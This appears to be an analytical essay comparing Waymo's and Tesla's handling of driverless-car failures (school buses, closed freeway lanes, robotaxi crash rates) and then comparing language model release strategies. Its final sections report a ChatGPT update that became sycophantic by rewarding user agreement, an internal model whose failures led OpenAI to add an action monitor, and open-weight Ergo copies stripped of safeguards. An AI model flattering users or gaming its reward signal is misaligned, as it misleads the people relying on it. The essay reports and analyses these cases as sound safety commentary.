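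California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas that had them: Phoenix, Los Angeles County, the Bay Area, Miami and Austin. The cars still drive on city streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

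By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company had no final fix for the freeway problem, and gives the number of entries into closed lanes as 11. Those 11 entries can't be a running total since April, because the earlier recall had already covered 13. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a second recall that day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

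### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymos began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August 20, 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

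The fault came from combining parts that were each reasonable alone, and the readiness review did not catch it. Waymo presumably did much of the testing over the summer, when few school buses run, so it would have had few chances to notice the fault in its recent driving.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22. In October its engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause. On October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the repair reached all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

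Austin's school district had recorded more cases, 19 by late November, including one in which a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the repair yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17.

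On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five human drivers also passed the bus.

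Waymo had repaired a fault in the software, but in January a human mistake led to the same result, a car passing a school bus. To prevent such failures, a company has to check the whole service, including the remote staff, and not only the part it has just changed.

### Did the school bus repair work?

NHTSA doubts that Waymo's earlier recall fixed its cars' school bus safety violations. In November 2026, the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

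How damning this is depends on how far the cars drove before and after the repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and at roughly 2 million miles a week, the cars drove about 18 million miles in that time. They drove about 180 million in the following year. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents before the repair and 60 after it, the rate per mile would have fallen by 85%, even though most of the incidents came after the repair.

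We can't do this calculation with the real numbers because they aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is hidden. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is mildly encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone catches it.

Waymo's repair was supposed to keep its cars stopped until the bus had finished, but a year later some still didn't wait, so even an 85% fall wouldn't mean the problem was solved.

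### Tesla and school buses

There is much less public information about Teslas and school buses. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina hit a 17-year-old who was leaving a school bus. The driver hadn't stopped, although all the bus's warning signs were on. NHTSA sent a special team because the car might have been using driver assistance, according to CBS News' *Feds investigating Tesla that hit student leaving a school bus*. If the driver was steering by hand, we can't learn anything about Tesla's software from the crash.

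Tesla's owners have driven billions of miles with FSD, so the software has probably tried to pass a stopped school bus at some point. But an attentive driver would usually brake, and then only Tesla could learn of the mistake. If the driver didn't brake, the bus's camera would record the violation but not whether FSD was on, and the driver would get the ticket. Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because the cars are recognizable by their roof sensors and empty driver's seats. The district couldn't have done the same for FSD, so we can't conclude that Waymo has the worse school bus problem.

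### Tesla's cars and traffic law

Tesla has recalled FSD twice, both times under pressure from NHTSA, according to KQED. The first recall was because Tesla had deliberately programmed the software to roll slowly through stop signs. The second, in February 2023, covered more than 362,000 cars with FSD Beta because the software broke other traffic laws.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars running red lights and driving the wrong way with FSD engaged. The opening notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers 58 incidents and about 2.9 million cars. The investigation seems to be still open more than a year later, with no known upgrade or recall.

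Since the 2023 repair, Tesla has moved to a single large network, which could learn from human driving to roll through stop signs again. The repair itself did not necessarily fail. A company that replaces most of its software has to show again that old faults haven't returned for new reasons.

Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from complaints to the agency. None of the nine visibility crashes did. Drivers notice when their car runs a red light, but they may never learn that poor visibility impaired its cameras. A company that relies on its customers to report faults will therefore hear a lot about errors like running red lights and very little about visibility failures.

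### What outsiders noticed

Waymo found the cause of its school bus problem itself, but the federal investigation began with a news report. It showed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around the front of a stopped bus, near children who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done this before.

The school district then supplied most of the public evidence that the problem had continued. This is a little surprising, because the Critic, Waymo's program for reviewing its logs, should have flagged each case first. Perhaps Waymo did know and judged the risk acceptable. When the Safety Board decided on the recall, it considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is fair for judging the overall risk to children, but it is a weak excuse for a fault Waymo had promised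 to remove.

Tesla has also needed outsiders to find failures. Owners complained about red lights, and former labelers said the videos had prompted new projects. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, offering three video links as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency opened a file on the petition two weeks later. The allegation may be wrong, but anyone with a phone can record this kind of fault, and both companies should make it easy to report.

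### Narrowing the domain

Waymo can stop its cars from driving somewhere before it knows what went wrong. After the May incidents, it restricted freeway driving within a day, four weeks before it had new software to install. It had taken the same approach to flooded roads earlier in the year. With no software remedy ready, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA.

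One of the best features of a gated release is that the company can keep its cars off roads where they have failed. The cars can't repeat the failure there, and the engineers get time to find the cause. But riders have to take slower routes or travel some other way, and the company gets no driverless experience on those roads to check the fix.

But the option helps only if someone takes it. In November, a Waymo was still driving on a freeway the day after three others entered the closure near Burlingame, and the national pause came only after California acted. In 2025, the school district asked Waymo to stay off the road while students were traveling to and from school. Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would. Waymo declined, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* notes that the company didn't explain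 why.

Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon professor, listed some milder options in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses. He also asked whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions. They probably should when the risk falls on children who aren't customers. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service a day in one city while it checked the repair, which seems a small loss.

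Tesla could also narrow its domain, for example by preventing FSD from starting in dense fog or when the car is heading straight into a low sun. That would inconvenience owners, and the software would have to recognize the conditions, which it did badly in these crashes. For glare, though, the car could calculate the sun's position from the time and its location. The presence of a supervising driver is a weak argument against such limits, because drivers may not know that they have to step in.

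### Speed, completeness and openness

| | Tesla, poor visibility | Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Waymo, school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case with a public date | November 2023 | April 11, 2026 | September 22, 2025 |
| Who noticed | NHTSA, from crash reports | Apparently Waymo | Waymo, and a news report |
| Cause | Cameras impaired, warning late or missing | Closure missed or ranked too low | New predictions set off an old feature |
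| First response | Work on an update after 7 months | Review after 9 days | Cause found the next month |
| Fix in every affected car | Not known | After 79 days | After 56 days |
| Seen again | Not known | November 5, 2026 | January 12, 2026, or earlier |

Waymo was faster. It took about two or three months to get from the first event to new software in every car, while Tesla took seven months to start sending an update. Part of the difference is that Waymo owns its cars and can update them whenever it likes. But Tesla also sends software over the air, and most of its delay came before it had an update to send.

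Waymo did well at getting fixes to its cars, but both failures came back, the freeway one after two rounds of repairs. Tesla's update might have affected a third of the crashes that NHTSA examined. We don't know whether the rest of the problem persists, because the public can't tell which cars have the update. Nobody has shown that Tesla's fix failed, but that isn't a reason to rate it as more complete than Waymo's.

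Both companies could make their repairs easier to judge by committing to a test beforehand. Waymo could have announced in June how many construction zones its cars would have to drive through, with specialists on board, before returning to the freeways, and how many mistakes would keep them off. Tesla could do the same for driving into a low sun.

Waymo has also been more open than Tesla, though partly because a company that files a recall must submit an account of the defect. Waymo's two accounts include dates, causes and the steps it took. Tesla hasn't filed a recall over visibility, so most of what we know comes from the regulator. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it would file a recall for each relevant change to the software and, if not, why not. Tesla had until August 12 to answer and could ask the agency to keep parts of the answer confidential. It could be fined up to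 about $139 million if it refused to answer.

Waymo's openness has limits too. It called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 11 entries into closed lanes. California didn't announce its order either. For six days, riders couldn't know that the state considered Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, and the public learned of the order only after the San Francisco Business Times reported it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

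## Whether supervised driving prepared Tesla for driverless service

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in June 2025, after its customers had driven roughly 5 billion miles with FSD. The robotaxis run a modified version of the software those customers supervise, so they are the most direct test so far of whether a system can learn to drive alone from supervised miles.

### The two predictions

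Elon Musk expected general software to make local preparation unnecessary. In 2024 he called Waymo's "very localized solutions" fragile, and in January 2025 he told investors that Tesla's Austin service would not need "high-precision maps of a locality", Reuters reported. Such software should work in a new city as soon as Tesla switches it on, so in July 2025 Musk predicted that the service would reach half the American population by the end of the year.

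It didn't, and Tesla also missed its target of giving customers unsupervised FSD by the same date. Musk then estimated that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data.

Waymo made nearly the opposite prediction in its August 2026 post, which calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", a peak that looks from below like the top of the mountain. Waymo argues that human supervisors and simulators smooth over some of the situations a system most needs to learn from, and that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving.

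Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the post and runs Waymo's onboard software, also said that single networks of the kind Tesla uses had failed to meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends favor Waymo, which has the most driverless miles. That is a reason to check Waymo's claims against what happened to Tesla.

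### From a dozen cars to eight cities

| Date | What Tesla did | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Opened in Austin with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor on board | None |
| January 22, 2026 | Began to remove the monitors | None |
| April 2026 | Opened in Dallas and Houston | Not known |
| July 2026 | Opened in three Florida cities | 380,000 |
| September 3, 2026 | Put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial use in Austin | 1 million |
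| October 18, 2026 | Finished its best week until then, with 558,000 driverless miles | 3.1 million |
| Early December 2026 | Was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida | Up to 10 million |

Tesla was slow to remove the monitors. In May 2026 it had only about 50 robotaxis in Austin, and some still had a monitor in the front passenger seat. By late July, paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles, but only 15% of those miles were without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

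Growth was much faster after that. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported the September milestone. The October figure comes from DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written brief on Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, but its mileage figure is consistent with the other counts. From July to October the driverless total grew by about 18% a week. Musk's estimate in July was lower, at "more than 10% a week", according to AllMind's transcript of the earnings call.

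The December total is less certain because it may include supervised miles. If it doesn't, weekly mileage must have kept growing by about 18% after mid-October. That is the same pace as before, so most of the 10 million miles could well be driverless.

Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles. Tesla has extended its Austin area to two northern suburbs, Round Rock and Cedar Park. According to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), the Cybercab runs in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on December 10, followed by Las Vegas and Arizona.

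Musk has already declared victory over Waymo, although Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week across the country, seven times as many as Tesla. Lambert (2026) explains in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in its best week, more than Waymo's spring average there of 406,000 miles a week.

### What happened at 10 billion miles

Tesla removed its first monitors in the same month that Musk gave his estimate. Customers had driven about 7.7 billion miles by then, judging by Tesla's yearly totals. When the fleet passed 10 billion miles in May, Tesla had only a few dozen robotaxis in Austin, and most of the growth came months later.

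Customers' cars still need a driver watching the road at around 17 billion miles, although 10 billion were supposed to make supervision unnecessary, and nothing visibly changed at that threshold. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*), but he also said Tesla had to be careful about expanding.

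The missed dates are evidence that Musk forecasts poorly, but they are weaker evidence against learning from supervised driving, because a method can work and still take years longer than its promoter said.

### Preparing Austin street by street

Tesla prepared for Austin much as Waymo prepares for a new city. For months before the launch, its staff filmed the service area, including traffic lights and road signs. Labelers in Utah annotated the video, focusing on passenger pickups and emergency vehicles. Three former employees told Reuters that the Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making it go smoothly.

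One of the former employees said Tesla had kept the area small so it could train the software on specific maneuvers on particular streets, and that "you can't get creative outside of that."

Tesla had done something similar for the Cybercab's unveiling at a film studio near Los Angeles in October 2024. For weeks, staff drove the prototypes along the planned route every night from 6 p.m. until dawn, and labelers spent hundreds of hours annotating curbs and road markings. The audience saw cars driving around the studio lot with nobody in them, and would naturally have assumed the cars could do the same elsewhere.

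This contradicts what Musk told investors about Austin, but it doesn't prove that the software would have failed without the extra work. Even if the software could already handle 99.9% of the intersections in the area, Tesla would still have wanted to find the other 0.1% before sending passengers through them, and filming every street is a sensible way to do that.

The prediction depends on whether each new city needs less work than the last. Four of Reuters' sources thought that scaling up safely could take years, and some called the preparation impossible to repeat on a broad scale. Tesla has since gone from three cities to eight in about seven months, so either the preparation has become easier or Tesla needs less of it. Tesla could settle the question by publishing how many hours of filming and labeling each city takes.

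Tesla's service can also be poor in cities where it has opened. Reuters reporters who tried it in Dallas and Houston found long waits. The three times one of them got a ride in Dallas, the car dropped him about 15 minutes' walk from his downtown destination, even though the destination was inside the advertised area.

### Crashes with and without monitors

Early reports estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed several times as often as human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis that found 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Using other benchmarks, Fortune (2026) put the robotaxis' crash rate at eight times the human rate, and Electrek had earlier put it at nine times.

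These multiples are probably too high, because companies must report even very slight contacts to NHTSA. If 22% of Tesla's 14 reports involved crashes serious enough to report to the police, as in the insurance institute's study, Tesla would have had 3 such crashes, or about one every 260,000 miles.

Comparing Tesla's robotaxis with each other avoids the benchmark problem. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports through September 2026. The table combines that count with Tesla's mileage, and the intervals show how much each rate could vary by chance alone.

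| Period | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to early 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
| Driverless, to July 2026 | 9 | about 400,000 | 22.5 | 10 to 43 |
| Driverless, August and September 2026 | 15 | about 1.6 million | 9.4 | 5 to 15 |
| All driverless | 24 | about 2 million | 12 | 8 to 18 |

Tesla's crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead describes as a surge. But Tesla drove about four times as far in those two months as in all its earlier driverless service, so crashes per mile fell by more than half. Because there were so few crashes and we know the mileage only roughly, the fall could still be partly luck.

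The crash rate also didn't rise when the monitors left. That is mildly good news for Tesla, though it doesn't mean the monitors were useless. On a 42-minute ride in July 2025, a monitor had to intervene at a railroad crossing, according to a passenger's post in Fortune (2025). If monitors prevented half of the crashes the cars would otherwise have had, the software alone would have crashed 35 times per million miles in the first period, and it must have become about three times as safe to reach 12 without them. The cars also drove in different places in the two periods, so we can't credit the whole change to the software.

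### The people watching remotely

Tesla can still supervise a car remotely after taking the monitor out of it. When the Austin service opened, Tesla also had staff watching the cars from elsewhere, and labelers saw these staff take over in the videos. If remote staff still watch the cars closely, the rate of 12 crashes per million miles measures the software and the staff together, just as FSD's record measures the software and the owner. The staff's effect depends on how many cars each person watches, because someone watching one car can stop it before it hits something but mostly can't when watching thirty.

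Remote staff can also cause crashes. Motorhead found five in which a remote operator was driving the car, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include none in which a remote operator was driving.

Excluding those three crashes lowers Tesla's driverless crash rate only from 12 to 10.5 per million miles. They still belong in the service's record, because Tesla needed the operator only after the software could not continue on its own.

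Musk said on December 3 that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely and that a tool to let owners do so isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He told shareholders that giving this ability to everyone on the internet "would be dangerous". That seems right, given the five crashes involving Tesla's own operators.

### Injuries and airbags

Comparing Tesla and Waymo on all reported crashes is unfair because NHTSA changed the reporting threshold in June 2025, and most of Waymo's miles from earlier years fall under the old one. Counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are better measures, since they depend less on what a company considers worth reporting.

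Tesla's safety report records no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between January 22 and October 18, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The table compares these counts with the numbers expected over the same 3.1 million miles at Waymo's rates and at the human rates that DoNews attributes to Tesla's report.

| In 3.1 million miles | Tesla | At Waymo's rate | At Tesla's human benchmark |
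|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 0, or perhaps 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Crashes that fired an airbag | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The figure is "perhaps 1" because Motorhead found, in the federal reports, a driverless crash that put someone in the hospital, but it may not have happened in the robotaxi service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the Austin launch. The two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, and the four in driverless service happened at about 5 miles an hour or less. If Motorhead counted one of the test crashes, both sources could be right; otherwise, Tesla's report left out an injury.

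This is a good record, even with one injury crash. By the earlier method for rare events, Tesla's true injury rate is probably at least 47% below its human benchmark with one such crash, or at least two thirds below with none. The record is also compatible with Waymo's rate, but Tesla's could be somewhat better or a good deal worse, since a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 12% chance of driving 3.1 million miles without an injury crash.

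The benchmark may be too easy, however. In July, The Standard noted that Tesla's service was often limited to outlying areas, where traffic is lighter than downtown. If the human rate in those areas were half the benchmark, the record with one injury would no longer be clearly better than human drivers'.

Tesla hasn't driven far enough to show anything about the worst crashes. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, people would have had 0.65 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, so they would have had about an even chance of having none. In July, Ashok Elluswamy said the driverless cars had had "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles, Smart Cities Dive reported. A typical driver would probably not have seriously injured anyone over that distance either.

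### Two open inquiries

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab on the day it entered commercial service. Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, but some of those standards assume a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks for the process and data behind the certification, including how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards didn't apply.

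This inquiry is more about the vehicle than the software, but it is still relevant to the release because the Cybercab has no manual controls. If a Model Y robotaxi gets stuck on railroad tracks, someone can climb in and drive it off, whereas passengers in a stuck Cybercab depend on the software or a remote operator.

On October 9, NHTSA opened its file on the petition about speeding in school zones. The file lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. But we would expect speeding, which Tesla's former labelers saw regularly, to carry over from supervised driving, and a robotaxi passenger can't slow the car down as an owner always can.

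### The case that supervised miles worked

Waymo's software had driven more than 20 million miles with specialists on board by the time Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in October 2020. Tesla's robotaxis had driven at most about 800,000 miles with monitors when Tesla removed the first monitors. The billions of miles driven by Tesla's customers are the obvious candidate for what made up the difference of about 19 million miles.

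In August 2026, critics could reasonably doubt that supervised driving had prepared Tesla for driverless service. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* noted that Tesla's total driverless mileage equaled what Waymo covered in a day, and said there was no clear evidence that Tesla's software was about to generalize. Two months later, Tesla was driving more than that total every week. If its system could only follow rehearsed routes, Tesla would have had trouble growing this fast without a run of serious crashes.

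Waymo's history also weakens the strong form of its argument. Nearly everything its software had learned on public roads by October 2020 came from supervised driving. The supervisors were trained specialists rather than customers, an important difference, but Waymo clearly thought supervised miles could prepare a system to drive alone.

Tesla's progress is hard to credit to its customers because AI also improved enormously between 2020 and 2026. Better networks and simulators would have helped any company reach driverless service sooner. They have presumably helped Waymo as well, since it now goes from employee rides to public ones in months. A fair comparison would be between Tesla and a company that started late, used the newest methods and had no customer fleet.

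### The case for the false summit

Supervised driving provides little training in what to do when nobody can take over. If FSD stops behind a delivery truck and can't continue, the owner drives around the truck, so the software never has to get out of the situation. A robotaxi does have to, and four of the five crashes with remote operators began with a car that couldn't proceed. Waymo says a supervisor handles such situations, and billions more supervised miles would mostly add examples of owners taking over.

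Tesla's own decisions are also evidence that its software isn't ready to drive alone everywhere. Tesla knows more than anyone else about how often FSD makes dangerous mistakes, and it chose to start in small areas, use monitors and remote staff, and expand gradually. Cybercabs can't drive outside their mapped limits. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that the Cybercabs Tesla is now building go to its own fleet, and that the first sales to customers will be a small pilot. This approach is close to Waymo's, which Musk had dismissed as slow and expensive. If Tesla believed its software could already drive alone anywhere, it would be giving up a lot of money by waiting.

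In July, Musk offered another explanation, saying that if a robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down, so Tesla was expanding only as fast as it could without hurting anyone. This constraint is real, and it would apply even to excellent software. Tesla's customers drive around 38 million miles a day. At Waymo's rate, a driverless fleet covering that distance would be in about 25 injury crashes every day, many of them the fault of other drivers. We therefore can't judge how good the software is from Tesla's caution, but the caution does show that Tesla hasn't been able to skip the stages Waymo went through, despite its supervised miles.

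The evidence so far fits a weaker version of each prediction. Supervised miles seem to have let Tesla start driverless service with much less specialist testing than Waymo had done, but the cars then had to learn some things that owners could not have taught them. How much they still have to learn is unclear, because crash counts are available for only a few million of Tesla's driverless miles.

The best evidence will probably come from Austin. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, and Tesla would match that in about 48 weeks at its October pace. At Waymo's overall injury crash rate, that distance would produce about 14 injury crashes, so a rate twice as high would probably be noticeable. The comparison would need both companies' crashes from the same streets and months, and a count of how often Tesla's remote staff took over.

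## Which approach language model releases resemble

Language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and they power assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers face a choice much like Tesla's and Waymo's, because laboratory tests miss many failures that appear only when people use the models. Most public releases resemble Tesla's beta, because almost anyone can use the model and users have to catch its mistakes. But some of the strongest models now come with restrictions closer to Waymo's, and one kind of release has no real equivalent among cars.

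### Four kinds of release

A chat assistant answers questions, and the user decides what to do with the answers. An agent takes actions itself, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve these actions one at a time.

A developer can also restrict a model to approved applicants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

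A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so others can run their own copies. Amazon (2026) did this on December 1 with Ergo, a model for programming and other agentic tasks.

| | Chat assistants | Agents with user approval | Mythos 5.2 | Ergo's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Nearly anyone, often free | Mostly paying users | Organizations that Anthropic approves | Anyone with the hardware who accepts the license |
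| Who supervises | The user, by reading answers | The user, by approving actions | The approved organization | Whoever runs the copy |
| Limits on use | Refusals and filters | The same, plus rules on which actions need approval | Approved purposes, with fewer filters | License terms, plus refusals that users can remove |
| How the developer notices harm | Complaints, ratings, monitoring | The same, plus records of actions | Reports from the organization, and presumably monitoring | Mostly from outsiders |
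| Does it publish exposure? | Some totals of users | Occasional studies of sessions | Apparently not | It can't know the total |
| How fixes ship | The developer changes the model on its servers | The same, plus app updates | The developer changes the model on its servers | As a new version, which users can ignore |
| Can it withdraw the release? | Yes, in about a day | Yes | Yes | No |

Releases of chat assistants look most like FSD after Tesla stopped screening drivers, but their position is worse than Tesla's because their users are often less able to notice mistakes. A Tesla owner knows how to drive and can see a cyclist, but people often ask a chat assistant about things they don't understand. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell when the answer is wrong.

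Fable's safeguards work somewhat like Waymo's operating domain, which keeps a car on city streets when it isn't cleared for the freeway. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps automatically send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that could do less damage.

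Access to Mythos is restricted differently, by selecting people instead of tasks. Tesla also selected people with its Safety Score, but it was looking for careful supervisors, while Anthropic is looking for people with good intentions. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both be very competent, but only the security team should have the model.

Anthropic also assesses its models before release, as Waymo does in its readiness review. In its assessment of Mythos 5, the predecessor from June 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from the model's own misbehavior to be low, but noted that making Fable 5 generally available created new ways for harm to occur. METR, an outside group that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the model was still far less capable than the company's engineers at AI research. Waymo's account of its review mentions no outside tester.

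The stages of a language model release can be much shorter than Waymo's. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and let only a handful of organizations use such a model. Waymo's employees rode on freeways for 22 months before the public could. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Fable came with limits that the restricted version lacked, but three months is little time to build those limits and find their weaknesses.

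The release of Ergo's weights is the one with no good equivalent at Tesla or Waymo. It is as if Tesla published FSD for anyone to install in any car, with no connection back to the company. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reports that the license forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards, but that versions without them were circulating a day after the release. Amazon can publish a better version or stop running Ergo on its own servers, but it can't remove copies from other people's.

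The danger is limited because few individuals can run Ergo at home and it is weaker than the best closed models. Its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the newest data center chips. On Amazon's own programming test, it solved 65% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and another downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, already beats it on several public tests. The safety risk depends on how much harm people can do with Ergo that they couldn't do without it, which may be little. The same reasoning would be much less reassuring for the first downloadable model that could do something really dangerous, and its developer might discover the danger only after publishing it.

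### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but at first released only a smaller version. The company worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It released larger versions over the next months and the full model in November.

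OpenAI was more open with each later release, though it kept some controls. In June 2020 it began giving developers and researchers access to its models through its own servers, where it could monitor how they used them. OpenAI later wrote that the misuse it saw was often different from what it had feared most. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT free to anyone who signed up.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It argues that real use reveals failures and misuse that research alone would miss, and that it is better to discover them while the models are weak, because mistakes then do less harm. The company also says that society needs time to adapt, and that people can't adapt to a technology they have never used. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people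 can, would be better than a sudden one.

The argument depends on AI progress being continuous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts a sudden jump to AGI with a series of slightly better systems. If AGI arrives in a jump, lessons from today's models don't help much, and the best a company can do is practice extreme caution on weak systems. If it arrives gradually, the company learns from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds the second view, and describes its treatment of GPT-2 as the "outsized caution" that fits the first.

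Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, and that the caution made sense given what people knew at the time. He seems to be right, since OpenAI released successive versions and had time between them to look for misuse, which is what iterative deployment means. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that the caution was a mistake either.

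In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the deeper objection that lessons from current models may stop working at the next jump in capability. Tesla's robotaxis are a mild example, since supervised driving had taught them little about getting unstuck. When a system does more by itself, it can run into problems that earlier versions never had, even if its software improves smoothly.

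"Iterative" deployment can mean either releasing a series of gradually better versions or releasing each version to gradually more people. Waymo does both. OpenAI's doctrine is mainly about the first, and the arguments for it don't require a company to give every version to hundreds of millions of people within a day.

OpenAI's experience supports the more gradual approach. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to keep working on a hard problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, changed the training, and added a monitor that evaluates a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. It then restored limited access. Improvement on the new tests also led to safer behavior in actual use.

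OpenAI concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It did, but this deployment was to a small group inside the company, much like Waymo's employee rides, so OpenAI could learn from the failures without anyone outside encountering them. OpenAI's *Our principles*, a broader statement, still supports iterative deployment but adds that it isn't meant to be the company's only safety strategy, which also includes technical work to make the systems themselves safe.

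### The flattering update

The five steps of the feedback loop fit one language model failure especially well. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Most of what we know about the cause comes from OpenAI's unusually frank *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked like an improvement on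 its own, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Waymo's school bus fault arose in a similar way.

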